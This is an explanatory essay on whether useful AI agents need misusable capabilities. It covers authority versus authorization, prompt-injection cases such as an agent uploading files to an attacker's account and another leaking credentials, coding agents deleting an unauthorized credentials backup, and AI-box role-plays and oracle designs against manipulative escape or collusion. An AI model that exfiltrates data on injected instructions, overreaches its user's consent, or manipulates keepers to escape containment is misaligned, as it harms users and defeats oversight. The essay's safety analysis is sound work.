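# Do useful AI agents need the capabilities that enable their misuse?

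## What would it mean for an agent to need a capability that can be misused?

An AI agent is a program in which an artificial-intelligence model uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment service, to take a series of actions towards a goal. People use agents to write software, manage correspondence, arrange travel and buy things. The same tools can also be used to do damage, since an agent that can send a message for its owner can send one for somebody who has hijacked it. How far an agent can be useful without being dangerous is a question for both computer security and AI safety, and it is hard to answer partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Capability" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the claim that useful agents "inherently" need dangerous capabilities has at least four.

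There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools for taking actions at its own discretion. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic when it pursues more complex goals, works in more complex surroundings, makes its own plans, and acts directly instead of advising a person. A system that plans and carries out an intrusion itself ranks near the top of that scale, far above a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker.

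The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains how a wrapper program turns that text into action. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a description of each available tool. If the task calls for a tool, the model outputs specially structured text that names it. The wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, without notifying the user, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs an ordinary reply. To schedule a meeting with Alice and Bob, for example, the agent would call one tool to find when both are free and then another to create the invitation. Adding a tool requires no retraining, because the model can work from the tool's description.

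Agents of this kind have improved quickly. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues asked one to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of a September launch announcement, describes always-on personal agents, each with its own cloud computer, that can connect to more than 4,000 apps. By December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could have an agent that notices a price cut on a television they recently bought and, once they approve, starts the refund request.

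### Competence, authority and authorization

An agent's competence is what the model can do, such as find a flaw in a program or write a persuasive letter. It comes largely from training, and the model has it in every product. The agent's authority is what it can technically reach or change, such as files, accounts, networks and money. Authority comes from the agent's tools and the passwords they use, and whoever sets up the agent can expand or reduce it without changing the model. Authorization is what the user has agreed the agent may do, which can be much narrower than its authority.

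Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe the gap between authority and authorization in practical terms: the available tools show what an agent can invoke, while authorization governs what it is allowed to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate the two, because users care both whether the system permits an action and whether the action matches what they wanted.

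Authorization can also lapse while an agent's competence and authority stay the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose owners tested and approved it under certain assumptions about market volatility. If a severe disruption makes those assumptions false, the owners no longer have grounds for letting the agent trade alone, even though its model, tools and credentials have not changed.

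Writers use "capability" for both competence and authority. Rescorla's "privileged capabilities" are a form of authority, namely access to a user's passwords, credit cards and files. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, meant competence when it told NIST that the capability that makes an agent useful also produces harm. It was referring to skill at finding paths the user did not spell out. In computer security, the word has a third, more technical meaning, which is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants use of it.

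People who give an agent authority can easily underestimate how much they have given. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that an outside report revealed in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Anthropic had restricted the agent to a list of approved internet domains, one of which was Anthropic's own service. A malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key, and the agent would upload the user's files through the approved domain to the attacker's account. The engineers had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but in effect it gave the agent every function that any listed domain offered.

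### Three routes to harm

Harm can start with the user, with an outsider, or with the agent itself.

Some users mean harm, and others do not understand what they are asking for. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and so has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A careless user can get a similar result by telling an agent to run a destructive command that the user cannot read.

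An outsider can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent may read during a task. This works because the model receives both that material and the user's request as text, and it can't reliably tell information in the material from planted instructions. Security researchers use the term "untrusted data" for content that someone other than the user may have written. Rescorla gives the example of a malicious email that causes an email agent to leak the user's mail when the agent summarises it. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent already has access to the mail. Chatbots share the weakness, but as Anthropic points out, manipulating an agent leads to a bad action rather than just a bad answer.

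An agent overreaches when it does something its user did not authorize, with no attacker involved. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked coding agents to tidy a directory of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but another was an old backup with the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted it. Qu and colleagues class this as a failure of authorization, not competence, because an agent can complete the stated task and still do the damage. The agent Claude Code overreached in 17.1 per cent of the paired scenarios when the prompt did not spell out what the user consented to, and in none when it did.

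Those scenarios contain deliberate traps. Lim and Neo (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary work in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model steer them towards a temptation, such as a colleague's valid credential in a nearby file. Roughly 70% of the runs got the lowest possible score for overreach, and the three models used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of runs. This evidence suggests that severe overreach is uncommon, but even a 1% rate is worrying for an agent that works all day.

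Overeagerness is only one reason agents overreach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also lists honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a private test copy, and models pursuing their own goals.

The routes overlap. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it. The prompt's setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. An attacker's instructions had reached Claude through an honest user. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argues that once people misuse an AI by telling it to act autonomously, everything after that first step looks much the same whether the harmful goal came from a person or the AI. How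 much the overlap matters depends on the defence. Never giving the agent a password prevents it from leaking that password by any route, but a safeguard that compares each action with the user's wishes fails when the attacker's instructions arrive through the user.

### An email assistant

Suppose an assistant summarises its user's inbox, answers invitations and pays an invoice. The same model does all three jobs with the same competence, but its authority differs from job to job.

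| Task | Authority the task needs | Harm the same authority allows |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | Read all incoming mail, including mail from strangers | A summary that hides or falsifies a message; exposure of private mail and login codes, if the agent has any way to send data out |
| Answer invitations | Read and change the calendar; send replies to organisers | Meetings accepted or cancelled against the user's wishes; the user's movements disclosed to outsiders; private data carried out in the text of a reply |
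| Pay an invoice | Read the invoice; start a transfer from the user's account | Payment to a fraudster, of the wrong amount, or twice |

All three routes can end in the same bank transfer. The user may approve a fake invoice without reading it. A fraudster may use hidden text in an email to tell the assistant that the supplier's bank details have changed. Or the assistant may find an overdue bill and pay it when the user asked only for a summary.

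The jobs are also more dangerous together. An assistant that can read mail but send nothing may mislead its user, but it cannot pass a login code to a stranger. If it can also answer invitations, it has a way to send the code. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents under attack, includes this situation in its simulated office, where the user asks how many appointments there are today and the attacker tries to have a security code sent to an outside address. Such channels are not always obvious. In one of the cases that Anthropic presented to NIST, an agent without email access relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

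### Four readings of the claim

The claim that useful agents inherently need capabilities that can be misused could be about single acts, tasks, whole agents or markets.

The strongest reading is the same-act reading, which holds that the useful act and the harmful act are the same, so nobody can prevent one and keep the other. Rescorla comes close to it in discussing competence, observing that models can produce harmful content because it is "qualitatively similar to legitimate use cases". For example, persuading a customer to renew takes the same skill as persuading a victim to hand over a card number. Anthropic's remark about unexpected paths suggests something similar, but Anthropic adds that whether a path counts as resourceful or unwanted often depends on context the agent cannot see. Somebody else may be able to see it. Paying a supplier and paying a fraudster are the same operation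 with different account numbers, but a list of known suppliers would usually separate them. The reading is therefore more plausible where nothing anyone could check beforehand distinguishes useful from harmful uses, and less plausible where the recipient, the amount or the source of the instruction does. Its best support comes from skills such as finding software flaws, which both defenders and attackers use.

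On the per-task reading, the claim is that for every task worth delegating, even the least authority an agent needs to complete it permits some harm. Rescorla holds that effective agents require access to things like passwords, cards and files, and Anthropic says that coding agents have limited usefulness without access to a user's files, command line and network. The email assistant fits the claim too. But the claim can be true and matter little. For example, an assistant that can only answer yes or no to meeting organisers can still accept the wrong meeting. A more informative measure is the blast radius of the least authority a task requires, which is the most damage the agent could do with that authority if it failed or were hijacked.

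There may be no single "least" authority for a task, either. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can process records locally or through a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Different plans for the same goal can need different authority, and in Shajari's formal treatment, two grants of authority can each be broader than the other in some respect. Tasks in which every workable plan gives the agent authority to do serious harm would support a strong per-task reading of need. A plan with narrower authority that completes the same task just as often would be evidence against it.

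A general agent does many tasks, and on the all-at-once reading it must hold the authority for all of them together, A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ …. The harm this permits can exceed the sum of the separate harms, as the login code shows. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent to which an organisation gives broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who compromises one minor tool then gains all of that access and can approve payments. But the organisation granted the access for convenience, so the example doesn't show that the agent needed it. Zhou and Zhang offer a better argument for the reading. They note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, since the agent may discover what it requires only after seeing intermediate results. Evidence against the reading would be a system that completes about as much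 work while following the rule of least privilege, under which a program holds only the authority its present task requires. OpenAI's figure of 4,000 apps doesn't help decide the question, because it counts what an agent can connect to, not what it must hold at any one time.

On the competitive reading, buyers favour whichever developer restricts its agents least, so developers loosen restrictions whether or not agents could work well within them. Anthropic warned NIST that overly restrictive approaches risk ceding ground to companies and countries less concerned with security. It has also loosened its own practice. In its account of containing Claude, the company writes that it now routinely gives the model enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected twelve months earlier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that from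 14 August new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start in a mode where automated checks replace most requests for the user's approval.

Restrictions would also loosen if agents had simply become more reliable, and Anthropic says that failures have become less likely. Not all the movement has been toward looser restrictions. Anthropic judged the blast radius of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too high for release in April 2026, and it told NIST that large enterprises and regulated industries want security guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. Comparing products that match in competence and price but differ in how tightly they confine the agent would provide better evidence. Customers leaving the tighter product would support the competitive explanation, while customers paying extra for it would cast doubt on that explanation.

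## Can an AI that only answers questions be both safe and useful?

The owner of an email assistant could take away its tools for sending messages, accepting invitations and paying bills, so that it can only answer questions. Writers on AI safety call such a system an oracle, and they call sealing an AI off from everything else boxing, confinement or containment. An oracle keeps all of its competence, but its only authority is to give answers. One of the oldest disputes in AI safety is whether even that is too much authority. The dispute produced the best-known argument that a powerful AI can't be useful without being dangerous.

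### From leaky programs to boxed minds

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there were AI systems that needed confining. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the result but doesn't want the program's owner to get the data. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other places where the program can leave data for its owner to collect. Legitimate channels are ones the program has to use anyway, such as the bill for its services, whose figures could encode information. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on how fast the computer runs.

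Preventing leaks already made programs less useful in the 1970s. A program that never called any other program could not leak, but Lampson judged this rule of total isolation "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer dictate what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Where enforcing that was too burdensome, the customer could accept some leakage and cap it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that engineers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little sacrifice, but that closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

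Lampson set aside another worry, that the program might not do what its owner advertised. He saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, though he noted that a cheated customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. That worry becomes the main one with a boxed AI, because the person who asked the question is supposed to receive the answer, and the danger is what the answer leads that person to do.

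A more ambitious box is a simulated world inside a computer, where an AI could act freely while its makers watched. Some writers call the ideal version a leakproof singularity, "singularity" meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence. Perfect leakproofing would defeat the purpose, because anything the makers learn by watching is a leak that changes what they do. The makers would also have to stop information leaking in, because an AI that knew enough about people could work out how to influence them. Present-day models already fail that condition because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. The idea is more promising for early systems that are not much cleverer than their makers, which people could study for a while before giving them access to anything.

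In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated boxing as one of several ways to limit an AI, which he collectively called capability control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, lists others, including incentives to cooperate, tripwires that shut the AI down if it crosses some boundary, and "stunting", which means making the AI less able or less informed. Capability control includes limits on authority, such as boxing, and limits on competence, such as stunting. But a boxed AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and it is hard to stunt an AI enough to make it safe while leaving it able to help.

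### The argument in premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose the building of AI far more intelligent than people, give a blunt version of the argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to their 2025 book. They point out that developers could make an AI harmless by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete, and that it would then be "safe, but useless". The reasoning can take this form:

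1. An AI is useful only if something it produces affects the world.
2. Any channel through which its output can do good can also carry output that does harm.
3. Therefore a perfectly sealed AI is useless, and a useful AI is never perfectly safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion, which is that whoever opens the channel loses the safety altogether. For that they need a further premise:

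4. A channel that permits some harm permits very great harm.

An AI can hardly be useful without affecting the world, but the effect can be small. A single yes-or-no answer may be very useful to a doctor choosing between two drugs. Researchers can also learn valuable things by studying a boxed AI. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, recommend using boxes this way, to test an AI before anyone relies on it.

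An AI that can help people through its answers can also do some harm through them. For example, a doctor who would act on a true "yes" would also act on a false one. But people can often limit the damage. Some answers, such as the solution to an equation or a route through a maze, are easy to check before anyone acts on them. In other cases, people can decide beforehand which answers they are willing to act on. If engineers ask an AI to choose among four bridge designs they have already approved, the most harm it can do with that answer is to pick the worst of the four.

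Yudkowsky and Soares support the step from some harm to great harm by imagining an AI that is allowed to talk only to one person, Alice, through whom its developers hope to obtain miraculous new technology. Alice would have to carry out many steps she did not understand, and would in effect become the AI's arms and legs. This is a convincing description of her job, because the instructions are long, no human can check them, and she acts on all of them. But the engineers with four approved bridges are in a different position, so the premise does not hold for every channel.

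Short answers can still be dangerous. Officials deciding whether to give a new vaccine to a billion people might ask an oracle for a single yes or no, and the wrong answer could be a catastrophe. The harm an oracle can do therefore depends on how much it can tell people, how much they stake on its answers, and how well they can check them. Using one to invent technology that no human could invent is risky on all three counts, and Yudkowsky and Soares see such inventions as the reason to build superintelligent AI at all. Their dilemma is serious for that use but much milder for choosing a bridge.

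### Could an oracle talk its way out?

Much of the concern about oracles is that a sufficiently clever one would persuade its keepers to release it. The best-known evidence comes from a role-play that Yudkowsky ran twice in 2002 to test the claim that an AI more intelligent than any human could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. He played the AI, and one other person played the gatekeeper, who decided whether to let it out. They talked in a private chat for at least two hours and agreed to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper $10 in the March test, or $20 in the July test, for not letting the AI out.

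The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists three more tests by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) remark in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that the person playing the AI succeeded surprisingly often in such informal experiments. Yudkowsky has since written that he won one such bet without any trick.

Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Because of the secrecy, nobody else can examine what changed a gatekeeper's mind, and the few dollars at stake were trivial compared with the stakes of a real release. He came to accept only opponents who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine giving in, which makes a defeat more striking but also makes the players an unusual sample. The fuller rules he wrote after the second test exclude precautions a real laboratory could take. The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends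 or a committee, and has to keep talking until the minimum time is up. Yudkowsky suggested committees as a variant for somebody else to try.

The role-plays are some evidence that a human can persuade a determined person to give in during a long, free conversation. An AI might well be more persuasive. But the tests provide no information about an oracle that can only reply "yes" or "no", because it can't hold such a conversation.

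### An oracle with nothing to gain from its readers

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed ways to control oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They thought every oracle should be physically confined, but that confinement was not enough, because an oracle that can affect the world only through its answers may still have reasons to give manipulative ones. Armstrong later worked with Xavier O'Rourke on two designs that try to address those reasons.

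Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that simply maximised its reward would give that answer. Their counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do so, and their low-bandwidth oracle is unable to.

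A counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. With some small probability, say one in a hundred, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. Otherwise, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before reading its answer. The oracle therefore gains nothing by trying to influence its readers, and does best to answer every question as if nobody will see the reply.

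The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E equals 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², whose average value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Suppose a firm's profit next quarter will be either £4 million or £8 million, with equal probability. An answer of 6 misses by 2 either way and scores −4. An answer of 8 scores 0 or −16 with equal probability, for an average of −8. The oracle does best by honestly reporting the average, 6.

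This safety makes the oracle somewhat less useful, because it forecasts a world in which nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company was heading for a profit of 25 and the network predicted 25, showing people the prediction would raise the profit to 32.5. As training went on, the network's error fell to zero for the hidden predictions but not for the public ones.

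Some questions call for a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. For example, a health agency may want to know how many people will fall ill if nobody acts on a warning. Other questions are expensive to ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to be ready to run a trial whenever an answer is erased, or the automated system will have no result to score the answer against. The operators must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second one's reply.

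The design's safety depends on the oracle's motives. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an agent that pursues exactly the reward they specify and cannot tamper with the system that awards it. Developers who train a real model with rewards can't assume that it will pursue only that reward. If the model has another goal that being released would help it achieve, a reward of zero will not stop it from writing a manipulative answer.

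### An oracle with a short list of answers

The safety of a low-bandwidth oracle depends less on its motives, at least for a single question. Its operators draw up a list of allowed answers, and the oracle can only pick one. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, which is one bit for a yes or no, five for 32 answers, and ten for 1,024. A free-text reply of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, could be any of 27¹⁰⁰ strings, so it can carry about 475 bits.

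Operators can make the list safe by examining every answer on it, or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Examining every answer is easy for 32 of them, tedious for 1,024 and hopeless for 27¹⁰⁰. Estimating a safe length is guesswork, because nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be. Armstrong and O'Rourke use five bits as an illustration. Under that limit, some questions survive and others do not:

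| Question | Allowed answers | Capacity | Can the oracle answer within five bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this part survive its load test? | 2 | 1 bit | Yes, and the test will check the answer |
| Which of 32 shares will do best next week? | 32 | 5 bits | Yes, but the answer may move the price |
| Which of 1,024 parts is faulty? | 1,024 | 10 bits | Only in two steps, with a check after the first |
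| How should we redesign the part, in 100 characters? | 27¹⁰⁰ | About 475 bits | No |

The share question is awkward because people always read this oracle's answer. If it names a share and investors rush to buy, the prediction may come true only because the oracle made it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore favour questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone reads it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, since it then determines the result instead of predicting it.

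The question about the faulty part needs ten bits, so an engineer might ask one oracle for the first five and another for the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the two could collude, with each supplying half of a dangerous message. Checking the 32 answers each oracle can give would not reveal the danger, because together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked. The remedy is to finish with the first oracle before asking the second. If the machine has 32 circuit boards with 32 parts each, the first oracle can name a board. The engineer replaces that board, sees whether the fault disappears, rewards the oracle based on the result, and shuts it down before asking the second oracle to name a part on the board.

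The information from one oracle also adds up over time, so ninety-five answers of five bits each carry as much as the 100-character reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, because otherwise it might give replies that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The oracle's motives thus matter again once people use it regularly, although an oracle with bad motives must still choose each answer from the list.

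An oracle that chooses from a short list can be used for some questions whose answers no automated system could score. For example, a funder could ask which of 32 research proposals is most likely to succeed, fund both the oracle's choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. That judgement can be entirely subjective, and the comparison costs the funder one extra project.

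The limit excludes any answer that people cannot list in advance. The oracle can pick the best of 32 proposals but cannot write a new one. This still allows diagnosis, selection and many forecasts, but it rules out design, programming and most writing, which make up much of what people now want from AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke's two designs are therefore a counterexample to the claim that every useful channel is very dangerous, but they do little to refute it for creative work.

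They also assume that the answer is the only way anything can get out of the box. Babcock and colleagues checked the major products for isolating software and found that every one they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years.

### Does computer science rule containment out?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that strict containment is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can give the right answer for every program and input.

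No checker can always report correctly, in a finite time, whether running a program would harm people. If one existed, it could be used to find out whether any program T stops on any input I, which no procedure can do in every case. We could write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can do no harm, and then performs a harmful act. The new program would be harmful exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would show whether T stops. To apply this result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could simulate any program and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world.

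The proof works, but it only rules out a checker that is right about *all* programs, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Plenty of individual programs are easy to check, such as one that prints "yes" and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that, by a related result called Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Programmers can still write a password checker and verify that it works, because they choose which program to write.

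The paper's definition of containment is also demanding, because a control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it run in every other case. The proof doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that refuses any program whose safety it can't determine. Such a checker would refuse some harmless programs along with the harmful ones. At the extreme, it would refuse everything, like the concrete around Yudkowsky and Soares's buried computers. The halting problem doesn't determine how much useful work a cautious checker would block in practice.

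Operators can also restrict the program's output without predicting its behavior. A filter that lets through only "yes" or "no" works the same way for any program, and a timer can stop a program that runs too long. Whether a "yes" leads to harm then depends on what people do with it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for restricted classes of programs and inputs and has been useful in applications such as train scheduling. They answer that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. That may be true, but a claim about what useful work requires needs evidence from the work itself. They also concede that people use their phones with confidence even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war.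 Their doubt about extending that confidence to a superintelligent machine is reasonable, but it rests on how little anyone knows about such a machine and would be just as reasonable without the theorem.

### What if other developers open their boxes?

Even a perfectly safe oracle would not protect people from other AIs. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala observes that one group's successful containment may do little good if another group later frees its AI on purpose. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala gives reasons why somebody might do this, including profit, competitive pressure, crime and terrorism. An owner might put an AI in control of a major corporation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the idea of boxing an AI quaint now that companies connect their models to the internet and let them run code. They think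 a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose control of the future to a more reckless one.

Babcock and colleagues reply in part that containment is meant to be temporary. They see it as a way to test AI systems while researchers work on others that would not need containment, because they would have learned what people value or would help their makers correct them. Containment would then have to hold only during testing, though it still wouldn't help if a rival skipped the tests.

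*Superintelligence 13* also raises the objection but suggests that it may be too pessimistic. A controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owner's goals, or it might at least help its owner reach a more stable situation. The first possibility seems doubtful, since the five-bit oracle could hardly compete with a rival that writes software all day. The second is more plausible, because an oracle that was good at choosing among research proposals could choose among proposals for making other AIs safe. An agreement or law that bound every developer would also meet the objection without changing the oracle.

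Pressure to weaken an AI's containment can also come from within a single laboratory. Babcock and colleagues worry that a container might work well enough up to a point, but that a researcher might then break something essential to its security to get around a limitation.

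## How much value is lost if AI advises and people act?

An oracle limited to five-bit answers can't write a program or plan a merger. A looser arrangement would let the AI answer at any length and leave people to carry out whatever they liked in the answer, which would take their time and attention. Some writers think this is worth the effort, while others think it takes so much effort that nobody will keep doing it for long.

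### Tools, services and a scientist

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that AI safety researchers were neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a data set. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software already separated calculating an action from executing it, so programmers could leave out the instruction to execute. Such a tool would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick anybody, unlike the oracles in this literature, which are often described as captives with their own goals.

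Karnofsky's proposal allows the AI to make plans of any sophistication but forbids it to carry them out. The AI could gather data only through a short list of safe methods, such as running a web search, but it could recommend collecting more.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rules out much less. His model, comprehensive AI services, is more a forecast than a rule, and treats general intelligence as a growing collection of services instead of a single mind with goals. According to Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, each service delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time, and may be superhuman at that task. The model allows agents as one product among others, though the reference article *Comprehensive AI services* quotes Drexler's view that they are not "a natural or necessary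 engine of progress". The abstract of *Reframing Superintelligence* mentions "potentially thorough automation of human tasks", so people need not carry out every action themselves. The model leaves out the single AI with an open-ended goal, such as one given a bank account and told to make money. Four years later, in a follow-up also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler judged that the model fitted the age of language models quite well, although the technology had turned out very differently from what he had anticipated in the original report.

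Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are stricter than Karnofsky because they want to prevent the AI from acquiring goals at all. They see dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes and pursuing them. They argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only estimate probabilities and explain them. It learns from a fixed body of data, is not rewarded for the effects of its answers, and keeps no memory between questions. It could still propose theories, design experiments, and estimate the chance that another AI's planned action would cause harm.

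Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a separate program, the scaffold, can run searches, query databases and adapt as it goes, while the predictor at the centre only makes estimates. They are answering the objection that a competitive AI has to do these things. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and the patch goes ahead only if the forecast stays within limits that people set beforehand.

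In the version by Bengio and Richardson's team, the check compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. Suppose the chance of a serious outage is 1% without the patch and 2% with it. The odds rise from 1/99 to 1/49, so the log-odds rise by ln(99/49), or about 0.7, and a limit of 0.5 would block the patch.

A predictor combined with a scaffold that installs patches is still an agent. The design moves the agency out of the model and into code that people can inspect, so it doesn't show that people can do without agents. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to the risk that the predictor itself develops hidden goals, and they exclude prompt injection and deliberate misuse. Their main theorem puts an upper limit of C × R on the probability of training a dangerous predictor, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with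 similar training error and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but those reasons depend on assumptions that still need testing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the nonprofit behind the project, describes extending the design to agents as part of the nonprofit's current research.

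### Do agents also think better?

The independent researcher Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are better at acting and also become more intelligent.

The argument about acting draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much faster a whole process gets when one part speeds up. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times faster. However good the AI is, this speedup can't exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, so better algorithms can at most double its speed.

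The pressure to remove the human reviewer grows as the AI improves. If an hour-long job includes six minutes of human review and an AI does the rest ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes, and review is more than half of that. Six minutes matter a great deal to a trading firm but very little to someone who pays one invoice a week. For many jobs, the more harmful delay may be waiting overnight until a reviewer is available.

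People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but later the human players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern reports that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, including mouse slips. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, and the board shows everything relevant. A person deciding whether to pay an invoice may know that the supplier never delivered the goods, which the assistant can't learn from the invoice.

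Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to just answer questions. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The agent may be much better, because it can choose what data to learn from, how long to think about each problem and what experiment to run next. For example, researchers who examine a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial would need.

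Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine closely, which changes nothing outside the computer. Picking training examples doesn't require access to anyone's email or money. Much of the evidence therefore shows that an AI becomes less competent if it can't make internal choices, but Karnofsky didn't propose restricting those choices.

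The argument is stronger for experiments and searches, where the AI has to reach the outside world to learn. Even then, a person could run each experiment a tool recommends, though this would add a delay between rounds. Karnofsky and the Scientist AI's designers also leave room for some automatic data gathering. The designers require that it improve the answer to the current question without training the predictor to steer the world.

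Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could undermine the arrangement in which AI advises and people act. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best way to reach some goal with the company's resources, which include the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which might be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or might lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. One commenter objected that a program told to suggest a plan and stop will stop, but the plan it suggests could still be one that turns it into an agent.

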